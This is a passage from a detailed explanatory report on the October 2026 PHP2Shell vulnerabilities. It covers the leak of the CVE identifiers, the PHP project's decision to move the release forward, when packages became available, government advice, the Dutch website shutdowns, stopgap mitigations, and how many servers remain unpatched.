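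The number of PHP2Shell victims is probably higher than the public count. Dream learned of the firewall campaign because it found the attackers' files, and most attackers don't leave theirs where researchers can find them. Many small websites keep few logs, so their owners may never learn of a theft.

### Whether the leak caused any of them

Nobody has publicly traced a confirmed break-in to the leak of 20 October. Most of the firewall attacks took place on 23 and 24 October, when the attackers could already study the published fix. Dream found that the attackers used a private exploit, apparently developed independently for these firewalls.

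The attackers may have started work before the leak. Dream's timeline of the campaign begins with set-up on 8 October, 12 days before the identifiers began to circulate and four days before PHP reserved them. If the attackers were already working on the PHP exploit, they had either found the flaw themselves or learned about it from someone inside the embargo. But set-up can also mean renting servers and installing general tools, which they could have done for a different attack before switching to PHP2Shell when it became public. Dated drafts of the exploit would show when they began working on it.

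The leak could still have helped the attackers by giving them an extra day to prepare. The attempts on the evening of 20 October more likely resulted from the leak, since they began soon after the identifiers and Calif's video appeared. However, the only recorded targets of those attempts were decoys.

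## How the PHP project brought the release forward

By the afternoon of Tuesday 20 October, the PHP project had a two-day-old fix that it planned to release on Thursday. After the CVE identifiers began circulating, it moved the release to Wednesday at 14:00 UTC, 23 hours after the leak began. EconoTimes, citing the PHP Foundation, gives the original time as 14:00 on Thursday, so PHP brought the release forward by 24 hours, not the 25 that watchTowr's post implied.

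### Publish, wait or move the date

An immediate release would have given attackers the least time to work from the leaks. Anyone who compiles PHP could have updated on Tuesday evening. But distributors were still packaging the fix, and the Foundation argued that many users would have had no easy way to update, as Constantin and Greig both report. Their only options would have been to compile PHP themselves, rely on partial protections or take their sites offline while attackers read the patch.

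If most packages would have been ready at 14:00 on Wednesday whatever PHP did, publishing the source code at 20:00 on Tuesday would have given attackers 18 hours with the fix before most sites could install it. By waiting, PHP left them with only the leaks during that time. An immediate release would have made sense only if the leaks already revealed nearly as much as the fix, or if distributors could have finished much faster once the code was public.

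The Foundation was defending its own decision, but Wednesday's events support it. Some Debian and Ubuntu users still couldn't install a package in the normal way half an hour or more after the release, so their distributors probably wouldn't have been ready the evening before.

Keeping to Thursday would have given the distributors more time to test, and the companies under the embargo had planned for that day. But attackers would have had 47 hours between the first leak and the fix. More information was also getting out, with Calif's video appearing only five hours after the identifiers. Chainguard broke the embargo on Wednesday morning with about six hours left, and would probably have done the same with 30 hours left.

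Moving the release to Wednesday gave distributors one more night and morning. The hour, 14:00 UTC, was also convenient for many administrators, because it was 16:00 in Berlin and 10:00 in New York. But it was 23:00 in Tokyo, so many Japanese companies would have needed staff to work overnight. PHP may have kept the hour planned for Thursday and changed only the day.

Redmond reported that Node.js, another popular system for running web applications, had announced its own security release for Wednesday. PHP's new date therefore gave companies using both two urgent updates on the same day.

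### PHP's notice and the right to release sooner

PHP's notice on Tuesday night told users to prepare to upgrade as soon as the release was available, but it didn't name the affected versions. The owner of a PHP 7.4 site couldn't tell from it whether the flaws affected them. Confirming that old versions were affected would have revealed little new about the age of the faulty code, because petecooper had already posted that the flaws went back to PHP 5.

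The notice allowed for an earlier release if details became public or evidence of exploitation appeared, and by Wednesday morning both had arguably happened. Calif's video had revealed some details, and Chainguard's images contained the compiled fix. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw exploitation attempts before the patches came out.

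The PHP project didn't bring the release forward a second time. According to Adermann, the participants kept reviewing the embargo, but Barnes doesn't report how many times they did so.

The people preparing the release had seen little reason to hurry further. In PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026), the release manager Daniel Scherzer said he had not yet seen a clean proof of concept that didn't depend on another weakness in the server. The release managers' chat contained no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws before the release. However, evidence was also arriving outside that chat, and the security companies had a better view of attacks than the release managers did.

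Chainguard's images were the best reason to move the release again, because they let attackers study the compiled fix from 07:41. Keeping the source code secret therefore achieved less than it had on Tuesday. PHP could have released at 09:00, when Europe was at work, but most American administrators would have been asleep, companies everywhere had scheduled staff for 14:00, and the distributors would have lost five hours. Waiting was probably still right, although the decision was much closer than on Tuesday evening.

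### Why the fix had to cover every instance

Volker Dusch, who handled communication for the fix, told Barnes, "We have to fix every place where this happens." An incomplete patch can help attackers as well as defenders. If the same mistake occurs in 40 places and PHP repairs 39, anyone comparing the old and new code has 39 examples of it and can ask an AI model to search for the fortieth. Meanwhile, owners who have updated believe they are safe.

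One of the hosts of PHP Architect's podcast raised the same concern. She said the security team has to confirm that a fix is complete, because an incomplete one can tip off attackers. That check takes time from people who also have to sort through a growing number of reports.

Moving the release forward gave PHP's developers one less day for checking. An advisory on 23 October covered a remaining, unlikely route to an attack, and one of the critical flaws patched in November came from an incomplete fix. But the developers had missed these problems during ten weeks of work, so they probably wouldn't have found them with one more day.

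### The people and the release

PHP released the fix in versions 8.5.12, 8.4.27, 8.3.36 and 8.2.35. The official 8.5.12 changelog, reprinted in The Dev Dispatch's *PHP 8.5.12 veröffentlicht* (2026), credits Arnaud, ilutov, Jakub Zelenka, ndossche and Nicolas Grekas. Dusch had singled out Arnaud, Ilija (ilutov) and Jakub, whom the Foundation pays to work full time. The username ndossche belongs to Niels Dossche, a regular contributor to PHP's engine, and Grekas is best known for his work on Symfony, a PHP framework.

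That release contained 90 fixes in 29 parts of PHP, most of them unrelated to the two flaws. The PHP project had apparently combined the emergency fixes with its regular bug fixes for version 8.5. This avoided a separate release, but site owners who installed 8.5.12 in a hurry also got dozens of ordinary changes, any of which could have affected their sites. A distributor that backports fixes can leave those changes out.

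Scherzer, who manages the releases of PHP 8.5 and 8.6, volunteered to publish the changes for all four versions. According to PHP Architect, he had set an alarm for 5 a.m. but woke at 1 a.m. with a headache, and he published the code at about 6:30 a.m. on four hours' sleep. These times are local and match US west coast time.

The team had planned to start the release at 13:00 UTC. At 13:35 Scherzer ran three commands that sent the commits to three code repositories, updating seven branches (lines of development) and adding four tags, which mark the exact code of each release. PHP Architect describes this as a single atomic operation, in which either all the updates go through or none do. If Scherzer had published the versions one by one, the first would have exposed the flaw in the others before he had finished them.

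ENISA puts the release at 13:40, five minutes after Scherzer's push, probably because the code appeared before the downloads or the announcement. Either way, PHP released the fix at least 20 minutes before the time it had announced.

PHP's own website runs on PHP, and many visitors were about to arrive for the update. PHP Architect's host Joe, another release manager, helped Derick Rethans patch php.net before the announcement. The patched version broke the directory listings on downloads.php.net, a minor fault that shows the update could cause trouble even on servers run by people who knew PHP well.

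Scherzer could have patched his own website early too, but chose not to. He said the community had trusted him with the fix to help release it, not for his personal use. Patching php.net early was easier to justify, since many people needed the site to get the update. Unlike Chainguard's images, a patched website also doesn't give visitors a copy of the program to study.

The advisory that PHP posted with the release included the details that Tuesday's notice had left out. According to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026), the advisory covered installations that handle web requests, including those using PHP-FPM, mod_php, FrankenPHP and LiteSpeed.

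### When packages became available

Most operators still needed an installable package. *PHP CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619* (Geniar, 2026), a guide for administrators, includes a log of when packages appeared. The table combines this log with the publication time of *PHP2Shell Patch* (Esselbach, 2026). The entries after 13:35 show when someone reported a package, so it may have been available a little earlier.

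| Time on 21 October (UTC) | What was available |
|---|---|
| 13:35 | PHP's source code |
| 13:50 | Ondřej Surý's packages for Debian and Ubuntu on amd64, Debian 13's own package for PHP 8.4, and packages for Ubuntu 24.04 on Launchpad |
| 14:15 | Ubuntu's security notice, though its standard installer couldn't find the packages; Debian 12's were still being built |
| 14:40 | Ubuntu's fix through the standard installer on arm64, but not on amd64 |
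| 14:53 | Surý's packages for every PHP version from 5.6 to 8.5 |

Ubuntu's makers build packages on a service called Launchpad, but apt, the standard installer, can't find them until they reach the public archive. This step held up users of amd64, the processor type in most web servers, for more than an hour after the release. Geniar added instructions for installing the packages directly from Launchpad, but administrators who relied on automatic updates had to wait.

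The delay came at a bad time, because the researchers published their website about the flaws at 13:55 and Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts to exploit them in the first 45 minutes. The PHP project might have avoided the delay by asking Ubuntu to confirm that apt could see the packages before anyone published the details. But archives and mirrors are public, so placing the packages there first would have revealed the fix, as Chainguard's images did.

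Volunteers also had to prepare new versions of Docker's official images, and some teams did not wait for them. Joe's consulting company used the public instructions for the official PHP image to build its own base image before the download servers became overloaded. It patched its first client's systems about 30 minutes after the fix came out. A small business without a developer could hardly have done the same.

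On 26 October, according to the *News Archive*, PHP rebuilt its ready-made Windows programs for all four versions because a bundled library called Brotli had a separate flaw. The rebuild was unrelated to the rushed release on 21 October, but operators who used these programs had another update to install. An attacker could reach the Brotli flaw only if an application had turned on automatic decompression of web responses in PHP's cURL extension, and this setting is off by default.

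### Surý and the older versions

Ondřej Surý directs engineering for domain-name software at the Internet Systems Consortium, a nonprofit. He has packaged PHP for Debian and Ubuntu as a volunteer since PHP 5. Debian and Ubuntu usually provide only one PHP version with each release of the operating system, but a site that needs a different version can get it from Surý's repository without compiling it.

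According to PHP Architect's notes, two packagers for Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, "Remy and Andres", interrupted their holidays to package PHP a day early. The names are almost certainly misspellings of Remi Collet, who maintains widely used PHP packages for Red Hat's family of systems, and Ondřej Surý. Moving the release therefore depended on two people being willing and able to work at short notice. EconoTimes reports that Surý told The Atlantic the work would have taken longer without him and that some users wouldn't have had the skills to do it themselves.

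Surý supplied ordinary packages for 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, which helped owners who couldn't compile the PHP team's source-code backports. His repository also covered 5.6 and 7.0 to 7.3, for which the team had supplied no backports, so someone had to adapt the fix further. Esselbach's report at 14:53 shows that all twelve versions were ready within 80 minutes of the release. Much of this work must have taken place under the embargo, so it is a good example of how early notice to distributors can get patched packages to users sooner.

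The press sometimes gave Surý credit for more than this. The headline of Hindustan Times' *Ondřej Surý* (2026) calls him the man helping to fix PHP's security flaws, although the list of changes doesn't credit him with the fix. By November the BBC had called him the man who saved the internet, according to iROZHLAS (2026), the Czech public radio's news site. Debian and Ubuntu also published packages, so many sites could update without his repository. But people running old PHP versions on those systems would probably have had no update that day without him. He told the Czech station that he had felt responsibility towards people rather than pressure or stress.

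Donations to this work were small. The largest individual donor listed on *DEB.SURY.ORG*, the repository's donation page, had given 7,250 Czech crowns (roughly €300) since October. Adermann argued on Mastodon that things could look very different if governments, hosting companies and large businesses that feared the flaws each gave the PHP Foundation $50,000 a year. But money for the Foundation wouldn't automatically reach independent packagers like Surý.

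### The precedent of Meltdown and Spectre

The best-known earlier disclosure to be brought forward was that of Meltdown and Spectre, two sets of processor flaws. To save time, a processor runs some instructions before it knows whether a program needs them. It later discards the unneeded results, but the work leaves traces that an attacker can measure to read protected memory. Google's researchers reported the problem to Intel, AMD and Arm in mid-2017, and the companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018.

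Linux developers prepared their defence against Meltdown largely in public. Outsiders noticed that a large change that could slow computers down was going into Linux unusually fast and with little explanation. In late December an AMD engineer proposed exempting AMD's processors from the change and gave a reason that hinted at the flaw. The Register outlined the problem on 2 January, and the next day a researcher in Amsterdam showed that he had reproduced an attack. Google and the other companies disclosed the flaw that day, six days earlier than planned.

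The change of date left some suppliers without a fix. Ubuntu's developers had been working towards 9 January and delivered their Meltdown fix then, so their users waited six days after the details became public. FreeBSD, another operating system, had learned of the flaws only in late December and released its main fix in March. Microsoft also dropped a grace period in which customers of its Azure cloud could choose when to restart their virtual machines, and began restarting the remaining ones on 3 January.

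The change of date probably wasn't the main reason several early patches caused faults. Microsoft had to pause its Windows update for some older AMD computers after it stopped them from starting, and blamed incorrect technical documentation from AMD. Ubuntu's fix came out on the original date, but it also stopped some machines from starting and needed a correction the next day. Both cases suggest that fixes this deep in a system can fail even when their makers get all the time they were promised.

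PHP acted on less evidence than the processor companies had. Outsiders had worked out Meltdown from a public patch. When PHP moved its release date, its patch was still secret and nobody had publicly shown their own working attack. Moving the date then gave PHP's distributors most of a day to finish before the details came out. Ubuntu users on amd64 waited more than an hour for a simple update, compared with six days in 2018.

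Even a short wait was more dangerous with PHP2Shell than with Meltdown. An attacker using Meltdown first had to run code on the victim's computer, and could then only read memory. An attacker using PHP2Shell could take over some servers just by sending requests over the internet. The PHP project therefore had a stronger reason than the processor companies to hold the details back until most distributors were ready.

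## How site operators responded

On the morning of Wednesday 21 October, European site operators had official warnings about PHP2Shell but no fix to install, unless they used Chainguard's images. Some blocked uploads or relied on a firewall, and others switched their websites off. The shutdowns are the clearest harm the leak did to the public, because people lost access to government and hospital websites that day and nobody has publicly traced a break-in to the leak.

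### What the agencies advised

One of the earliest official warnings was CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026). The page is dated 20:33 on 20 October, with no time zone, but its revision history lists 21 October. CERT-EU told organisations to prepare to patch immediately, and advised those that couldn't to consider isolating their internet-facing applications from public networks until a fix was available.

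CERT-EU also wrote that the flaws could affect every version from PHP 5 onwards. PHP's own notice hadn't named any versions, so CERT-EU cited a Mastodon post by Kevin Beaumont that repeated the Hacker News leak. Without the leak, owners of old sites wouldn't have had this warning that night.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice in *Critical security issue affecting PHP*. It told organisations to find every system running PHP, starting with those facing the internet, and watch them for malicious activity. It also told them to consider taking offline any system they couldn't fix immediately.

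*Multiples vulnérabilités dans PHP* (2026), from France's response team CERT-FR, was also published before the release. It recommended isolating any machine running an unsupported version of PHP, then moving it to a supported one. Its list of affected versions included PHP 6, which PHP's developers abandoned before release. CERT-FR also offered two temporary workarounds but warned that it hadn't validated them.

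The American agencies published their advice after the fix came out. According to *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026), CISA wrote that it had not yet seen any exploitation. CISA told organisations to patch at once and to take PHP systems offline if they couldn't. The NSA, which protects the US government's most sensitive systems, gave organisations the same advice and also advised them to log more network activity.

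| Agency | Published | Advice for systems that couldn't get an immediate fix |
|---|---|---|
| CERT-EU | Before the release | Consider isolating internet-facing applications |
| NCSC | Before the release | Consider taking the system offline |
| CERT-FR | Before the release | Isolate unsupported versions; two unvalidated workarounds |
| CISA | After the release | Take PHP systems offline until patched or updated |
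| NSA | After the release | Take the system offline until fully mitigated |

CERT-EU and the NCSC used milder words than CISA and the NSA, but their advice applied to far more sites because they published it before the release, when almost nobody could patch. They were in effect asking nearly every operator of a PHP site to consider shutting it down. By the time CISA and the NSA published, many operators could install the update instead.

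The NCSC later made taking sites offline more of a last resort. By 22 October it was suggesting this step to operators who couldn't apply temporary mitigations or would take too long to apply them, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Security Flaws Put Website Uptime at Risk After Dutch Shutdowns* (2026).

ENISA issued a joint warning with CERT-EU, the European Commission, Europol's cybercrime centre and the network of national response teams, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Flaws Prompt Precautionary Shutdowns Across European Public Services* (2026). The warning came after the release, since it gave the time of the fix.

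The advice on old versions was less reliable. The NSA told organisations to replace end-of-life PHP because it "will not be compatible with patching". But the PHP security team had written fixes for 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, and Ondřej Surý had packages for versions back to 5.6 that afternoon. Someone with a PHP 7.4 site who read only the NSA's page might have begun a migration lasting weeks when an update would have taken minutes. CISA's wording was better because it let owners of old versions return once they had patched or upgraded.

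The NSA also wrote that servers running affected versions "are exploitable", which went beyond the evidence for PHP-FPM, where the danger depended on the application. This was a reasonable simplification for an urgent warning, since many small operators wouldn't know whether their server used PHP-FPM or mod_php, and the update was the same for both.

### Who went offline

The best-documented shutdowns were in the Netherlands. *Government websites taken offline over hacking vulnerabilities* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported at 11:13 UTC on Wednesday that the Dutch parliament, the data protection authority, the national cyber security centre and the government portal MijnOverheid had closed their sites.

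Private organisations also took their sites offline as a precaution. Hart van Nederland's *Digitale systemen van overheden en hoger onderwijs uit voorzorg offline* (2026) lists a football club, a police union, the pharmacists' association and the bus company EBS. Notices on the sites mentioned only maintenance, so visitors could not tell whether a site was down because of a precaution, an ordinary fault or a break-in.

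**Rijkswaterstaat** is the government agency that runs the main Dutch roads and waterways. While its site was down, drivers couldn't see the full overview of current traffic, according to Dagblad010's *Diverse websites weer online na beveiligingslek in PHP* (2026). Navigation apps could replace some of that information. The site was back by 21:26 UTC, when Dagblad010 published its report.

The length of the outage is unclear. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) links to a Rijkswaterstaat post on X about the outage, whose ID shows it was posted at 14:52 UTC. If that post announced the shutdown, Rijkswaterstaat closed the site after the fix was out, and the site was down for at most six and a half hours. The site was down for longer if the post was an update on an existing outage.

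**MijnOverheid and DigiD.** MijnOverheid lets people view their personal records and arrange matters to do with work and housing, and DigiD is the login for many Dutch public services. Logius, the government organisation that runs both, took MijnOverheid offline as a precaution. Late that afternoon, Prime Minister Rob Jetten wrote that both would return once it was safe, as Dagblad010's *Van Weel* (2026) reports. MijnOverheid was therefore down for at least roughly four hours. It was back that evening, when DigiD was still unreachable.

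That order is odd, because people normally log in to MijnOverheid with DigiD. The report may have meant that only DigiD's information website was still down and the login already worked. If the login was also down, restoring MijnOverheid helped people very little.

NotuBiz runs a platform on which more than 100 municipalities, provinces and water boards share official information, including with council members. It switched the platform off as a precaution and said it had no sign of a breach. Hart van Nederland reported the shutdown at about 09:40 UTC, so if NotuBiz waited for the fix, the outage lasted at least four hours.

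Stichting Ambulance Wens, a charity that takes terminally ill people on a last outing, had its public website working again by about 17:00 UTC, but its staff still couldn't open the digital schedule with the details of those trips. Dagblad010 also had to take its website offline, and reports that several hospitals' sites returned that day.

EconoTimes mentions restrictions outside the Netherlands, at the European Patent Office and at Valtiolle.fi, the Finnish state's job site. No one seems to have added up what all these outages cost.

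### Whether the shutdowns were worth it

Going offline is worthwhile if the expected loss from a break-in is larger than the cost of the outage. For example, a shop that loses €500 for every hour it is closed would lose €3,000 by closing for six hours. If a break-in would cost it €200,000, closing is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in during those hours is above 1.5%.

Before the release, an ordinary site was probably much less likely to be compromised. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for millions of websites, saw fewer than 10,000 attempts in the ten hours before disclosure. Even if it had only five million sites and every attempt had compromised a different one, attackers would have reached less than 0.2% of them. Cloudflare may have missed some attempts, but the shop would have benefited from closing only if Cloudflare had missed most of them.

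Nobody had those numbers on Wednesday morning. An attacker with a secret exploit would also be more likely to choose DigiD, a government login system, than a shop, and a theft of login data could harm people for years. Logius therefore had good reason to be more careful, and much more reason than a football club did.

Many shutdowns were also poorly timed. Attempts rose at least thirteenfold once the fix was public, so the most dangerous hours were between the release and a site's own update. A shop behind a good firewall could have stayed open until 13:40 and then closed until it had patched. This plan carried a risk, because PHP had said it might release early, so someone would have had to be watching for the release.

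To protect a site, a shutdown also had to stop requests from reaching PHP. WordPress's built-in maintenance page doesn't do this, because PHP generates it. The worst attack on mod_php worked before any of the site's own code ran, so a site showing that page could have been as vulnerable as before. Operators were safer if they stopped PHP or had the web server itself refuse requests. Visitors usually couldn't tell from the notice which method a site had used, and some sites that appeared offline may have had no extra protection.

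David van Weel, the Dutch justice minister, acknowledged that taking so many websites offline had an impact on a digital society. Some of these outages would probably have happened without the leak, since PHP had always planned to announce the release in advance. But without leaked details to worry about, the agencies would have had less reason to suggest isolation before a fix existed.

### The other choices before the patch

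Operators who stayed online had three main ways to lower the risk. Going offline is included in the table for comparison.

| Choice | What it protected against | What it broke | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going offline | All web attacks, if requests no longer reached PHP | The whole service | Break-ins that had already happened |
| Firewall rules | Requests the rules recognised | Little, unless a rule blocked a real visitor | New variants and requests that bypassed the firewall |
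| Turning off upload progress | One route to one of the flaws | Some upload progress bars | The other flaw |
| Blocking multipart requests | Attacks sent as form uploads | File uploads and some ordinary forms | Other ways of running PHP out of memory |

Cloudflare's firewall rules were the easiest choice because Cloudflare turned them on by default, at 03:02 UTC on Wednesday. They gave some protection even to sites whose owners had never heard of PHP. But the security firm Malwarebytes (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell: Why websites are going offline for emergency security updates* that Cloudflare's technology chief, Dane Knecht, called the rules a stopgap.

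The rules covered only traffic that passed through Cloudflare. A server usually has its own internet address, and an attacker who finds it can send requests directly to the server. Operators can prevent this by making the server refuse requests that don't come through Cloudflare, but many never set this up.

The upload-progress feature lets a website show how much of a file it has received. PHP keeps the figures in the visitor's session, the temporary record that also stores things such as login status. Turning the feature off takes one line in PHP's settings, and few visitors would miss the progress bar. CERT-FR noted that servers running PHP-FPM might need a second setting, because PHP-FPM's own configuration can override the first.

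It also achieved little by itself because, as CERT-FR pointed out, it helped against only one of the two flaws. When someone suggested that it might be enough, the PHP core developer Gina Peter Banyard replied at 02:13 UTC on Wednesday that the only mitigation was to update PHP, adding, "I sadly know too much." *PHP2Shell*, Michael Tsai's (2026) collection of reactions, includes the exchange.

Blocking multipart requests covered more. Browsers use the multipart format to send forms with attached files and some forms without them. A news site where only editors uploaded files could block the format for a day with little trouble, but a school that collected homework online or a town that took permit applications with drawings would lose a central part of its service. CERT-FR suggested that sites unable to block these requests monitor them closely.

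The developer Vincent Schmalbach, whom Tsai quotes, recommended using both changes for a few hours. He had checked them against PHP's source code but said they weren't official. His rule for blocking uploads worked only on Apache, so sites on other web servers needed a different one.

For most small sites, the sensible choice on Tuesday night was to combine all three measures. They took little effort, could be undone, and together blocked more attacks than any one alone. But operators couldn't measure how much risk remained, because the embargo barred the people who knew from saying. A site holding medical records had more reason to go offline than one holding recipes, even if both used the same settings.

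### Patching one server

Suppose a museum runs its WordPress site on Ubuntu 24.04 with Apache and mod_php. Its administrator reads the news on Wednesday afternoon and has to complete several steps. If any of them goes wrong, the server could remain vulnerable.

The first step is to find every copy of PHP. The main site certainly has one, because it runs on WordPress, which needs PHP. The command that prints PHP's version in a terminal may report on a different copy from the one Apache uses, so it is more reliable to make a temporary page that calls PHP's built-in information function and open it in a browser. The administrator should delete the page afterwards, because it reveals the server's settings.

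The museum may have other copies of PHP. Its ticket shop might run in a container with its own copy, and its firewall might have a control panel written in PHP. CISA warned that PHP is often part of other software and may not be directly visible. Georgios Smaragdakis, a professor of cybersecurity at Delft, discussed the same problem with van der Ceelen (2026) in *PHP vulnerabilities expose the risks of hidden dependencies*. The administrator usually can't replace PHP inside a commercial device and has to wait for the device's maker to update it.

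The next step is to get the fix from the right source, which depends on how PHP was installed. Malwarebytes reminded owners that updating WordPress or its plugins doesn't update PHP. On rented web space, only the hosting company can update PHP, so the owner has to ask whether it has. The museum runs its own server and gets the update from Ubuntu, or from Surý's repository if a previous administrator added it. If someone compiled PHP by hand, the normal update command will succeed without updating that copy.

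The ticket shop's administrator has to rebuild the container's image on a repaired base and start a new container from it. A PHP update made inside the running container lasts only until someone recreates the container, which brings back the old version. If the build instructions name an exact old version of PHP, rebuilding the image produces the vulnerable version again.

Then PHP has to restart, because a program running on Linux can keep using the old code in memory after an update replaces the file on disk. Packages often restart the service automatically, but not in every setup. The administrator has to restart Apache when using mod_php, or the PHP service when using PHP-FPM.

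Confirming the fix is the most confusing part. The PHP project fixed the 8.3 branch in version 8.3.36, but Ubuntu 24.04 backports security fixes to PHP 8.3.6, so the museum's server still reports 8.3.6 after a successful update. A scanner that checks only this number will flag the server as vulnerable, and a tired administrator could easily misread one number as the other.

An administrator can check whether Ubuntu's PHP package includes the fixes by comparing its full version number with the one in Ubuntu's security notice, or by looking for the two CVE identifiers in the package's list of changes. It also helps to check that Apache's processes started after the update. Running a public exploit is a poor test because several of those in circulation did nothing against ordinary servers.

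An intruder who broke in before a server was patched may still have access to it. CISA advised operators to look for PHP workers that start a command shell or download tools, which websites rarely need to do. An operator who finds signs of a break-in should also change the database password and other secrets, because researchers had shown that attackers could read them from PHP's memory.

All this might take an experienced administrator an hour, but the museum may not have one. Alspach notes that how quickly an organisation can respond may vary greatly with its size. A large company can assign a team to find forgotten servers, while a small one may depend on a freelancer who built the site years ago.

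### The advisory of 23 October

Two days after the release, operators who had completed these steps learned from PHP's 23 October advisory that the fix had left open a route to an attack. PHP considered the attack unlikely to work, and there was no new version to install. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026), published three days later, is probably about the same bug. Its headline said the bug would not get an emergency patch.

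The PHP project had a reasonable case for waiting. A second emergency within a week would have taken up the time of the same few developers and packagers, and made administrators repeat the whole procedure for a small risk. Some would have ignored it, and might then have ignored the next serious one too. A rushed repair could also have left another vulnerability.

Operators faced a publicly known weakness for almost four weeks, until 19 November. Those who had tightened their firewall rules in October had reason to keep them in place, especially if their sites handled sensitive data.

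The November release was easier to prepare for. *Alert* (Paločková, 2026), a notice from the Czech academic network CESNET, passed on PHP's planned release time of 14:00 to 14:30 UTC. PHP had also said in advance that the critical flaws affected only unusual configurations or setups. Its October notice had given operators almost no information to judge their own risk by, so many had to assume the worst.

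Arghire reports that an attacker could use the new flaws to crash a PHP worker on an affected site or run code with that worker's privileges. The museum had to update and restart again, less than a month after the last time.

### How many servers are still vulnerable

Several organisations have published figures on the remaining exposure. They count different things, so a reader can't subtract one from another.

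| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5.1 million | Internet addresses running PHP |
| VirusTotal | At least 758,000 (15%) | Those addresses with an end-of-life version |
| Censys, by 27 October | More than 10 million of 42 million | Internet-facing PHP services with the fix |
| Arghire, 30 October | More than 22.6 million | Internet-facing systems that were potentially vulnerable |
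| BNR, 23 October | More than 50 of over 900 | Dutch municipal websites that were possibly vulnerable |
| Cisco Talos | About half | Vulnerable systems that may never get the fix |

VirusTotal, Google's service for checking suspicious files and addresses, counted addresses, while Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted services. One address can host thousands of small websites and run several services, which may partly explain why Censys's count was about eight times as high. The two may also recognise PHP differently.

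VirusTotal's 15% is the share of addresses running an old version of PHP, not the share without the fix. Some servers with PHP 7.4 may be protected by Surý's repaired packages, and some with PHP 8.4 may lack the fix because they haven't been updated since the summer. The 15% is a minimum because many servers don't reveal their PHP version.

Greig reports that, by Censys's count, about 24% of PHP services had the fix six days after the release. The true share was probably higher. If Censys relied on version numbers, it would have missed backported fixes like the museum's, and a large share of the world's web servers run Debian or Ubuntu, which backport fixes.

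Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, forecast that about half of the vulnerable systems would never get the fix. If that forecast and VirusTotal's 15% applied to the same group of machines, most of the permanently unpatched systems would be on versions that PHP still supported in October. The usual explanation, that old versions can't be updated, would then account for less than a third of them, and neglect would be the larger problem.

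The groups differ, however. Talos's estimate may include devices whose owners often don't know they contain PHP. Malwarebytes expected the long-term danger to come from such devices and from abandoned websites. Greig also reports that experts fear millions of websites run PHP versions too old to update. That fear is often too pessimistic for ordinary Debian and Ubuntu servers, since Surý patched even PHP 5.6, but his packages don't help servers that nobody maintains.

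*Tientallen gemeentelijke websites nog kwetsbaar na groot PHP-lek* (Hartholt, 2026) reports that the radio station BNR checked Dutch municipal websites two days after the release and found that about one in eighteen was possibly still vulnerable. BNR also found problems at ministries and provinces. Almost none of the affected sites were main pages. They dealt with subjects such as asylum, tourism and sustainability subsidies, according to Dagblad010's *Tientallen overheidssites kwetsbaar voor aanvallen door oude PHP* (2026). Governments often set up such sites for a single project, and it may be unclear afterwards who maintains them.

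BNR got nearly the same result from two different scanners, which makes a simple technical error less likely. But if both scanners read the version number, both would have wrongly flagged servers with backported fixes. Even so, the municipalities did much better than the internet as a whole. Unlike most sites on Censys's list, they had been in the national news for two days. Chronicle.lu's *CERC Welcomes ‘Swift Response’ Following Discovery of PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the Luxembourg government's cyber risk unit was also pleased with the country's response in its assessment on 30 October.

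Greig writes that it was unclear how many US federal systems used PHP, so outsiders could not judge how well CISA's order to patch by 29 October worked.

Patching rates from November would be the best test of Talos's forecast, but nobody seems to have published any for the internet as a whole. If operators had kept patching a quarter of the remaining services every six days, about half would have had the fix by 5 November. But the pace usually slows, because attentive operators patch first and the rest don't follow the news. Some of the remaining machines will stay online without the fix until their owners stop paying for them.

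Any later count of patched servers is also ambiguous unless it specifies the fix. A server updated on 21 October and not updated again was protected from most of PHP2Shell, but from 19 November it lacked the fixes for seven more critical flaws.
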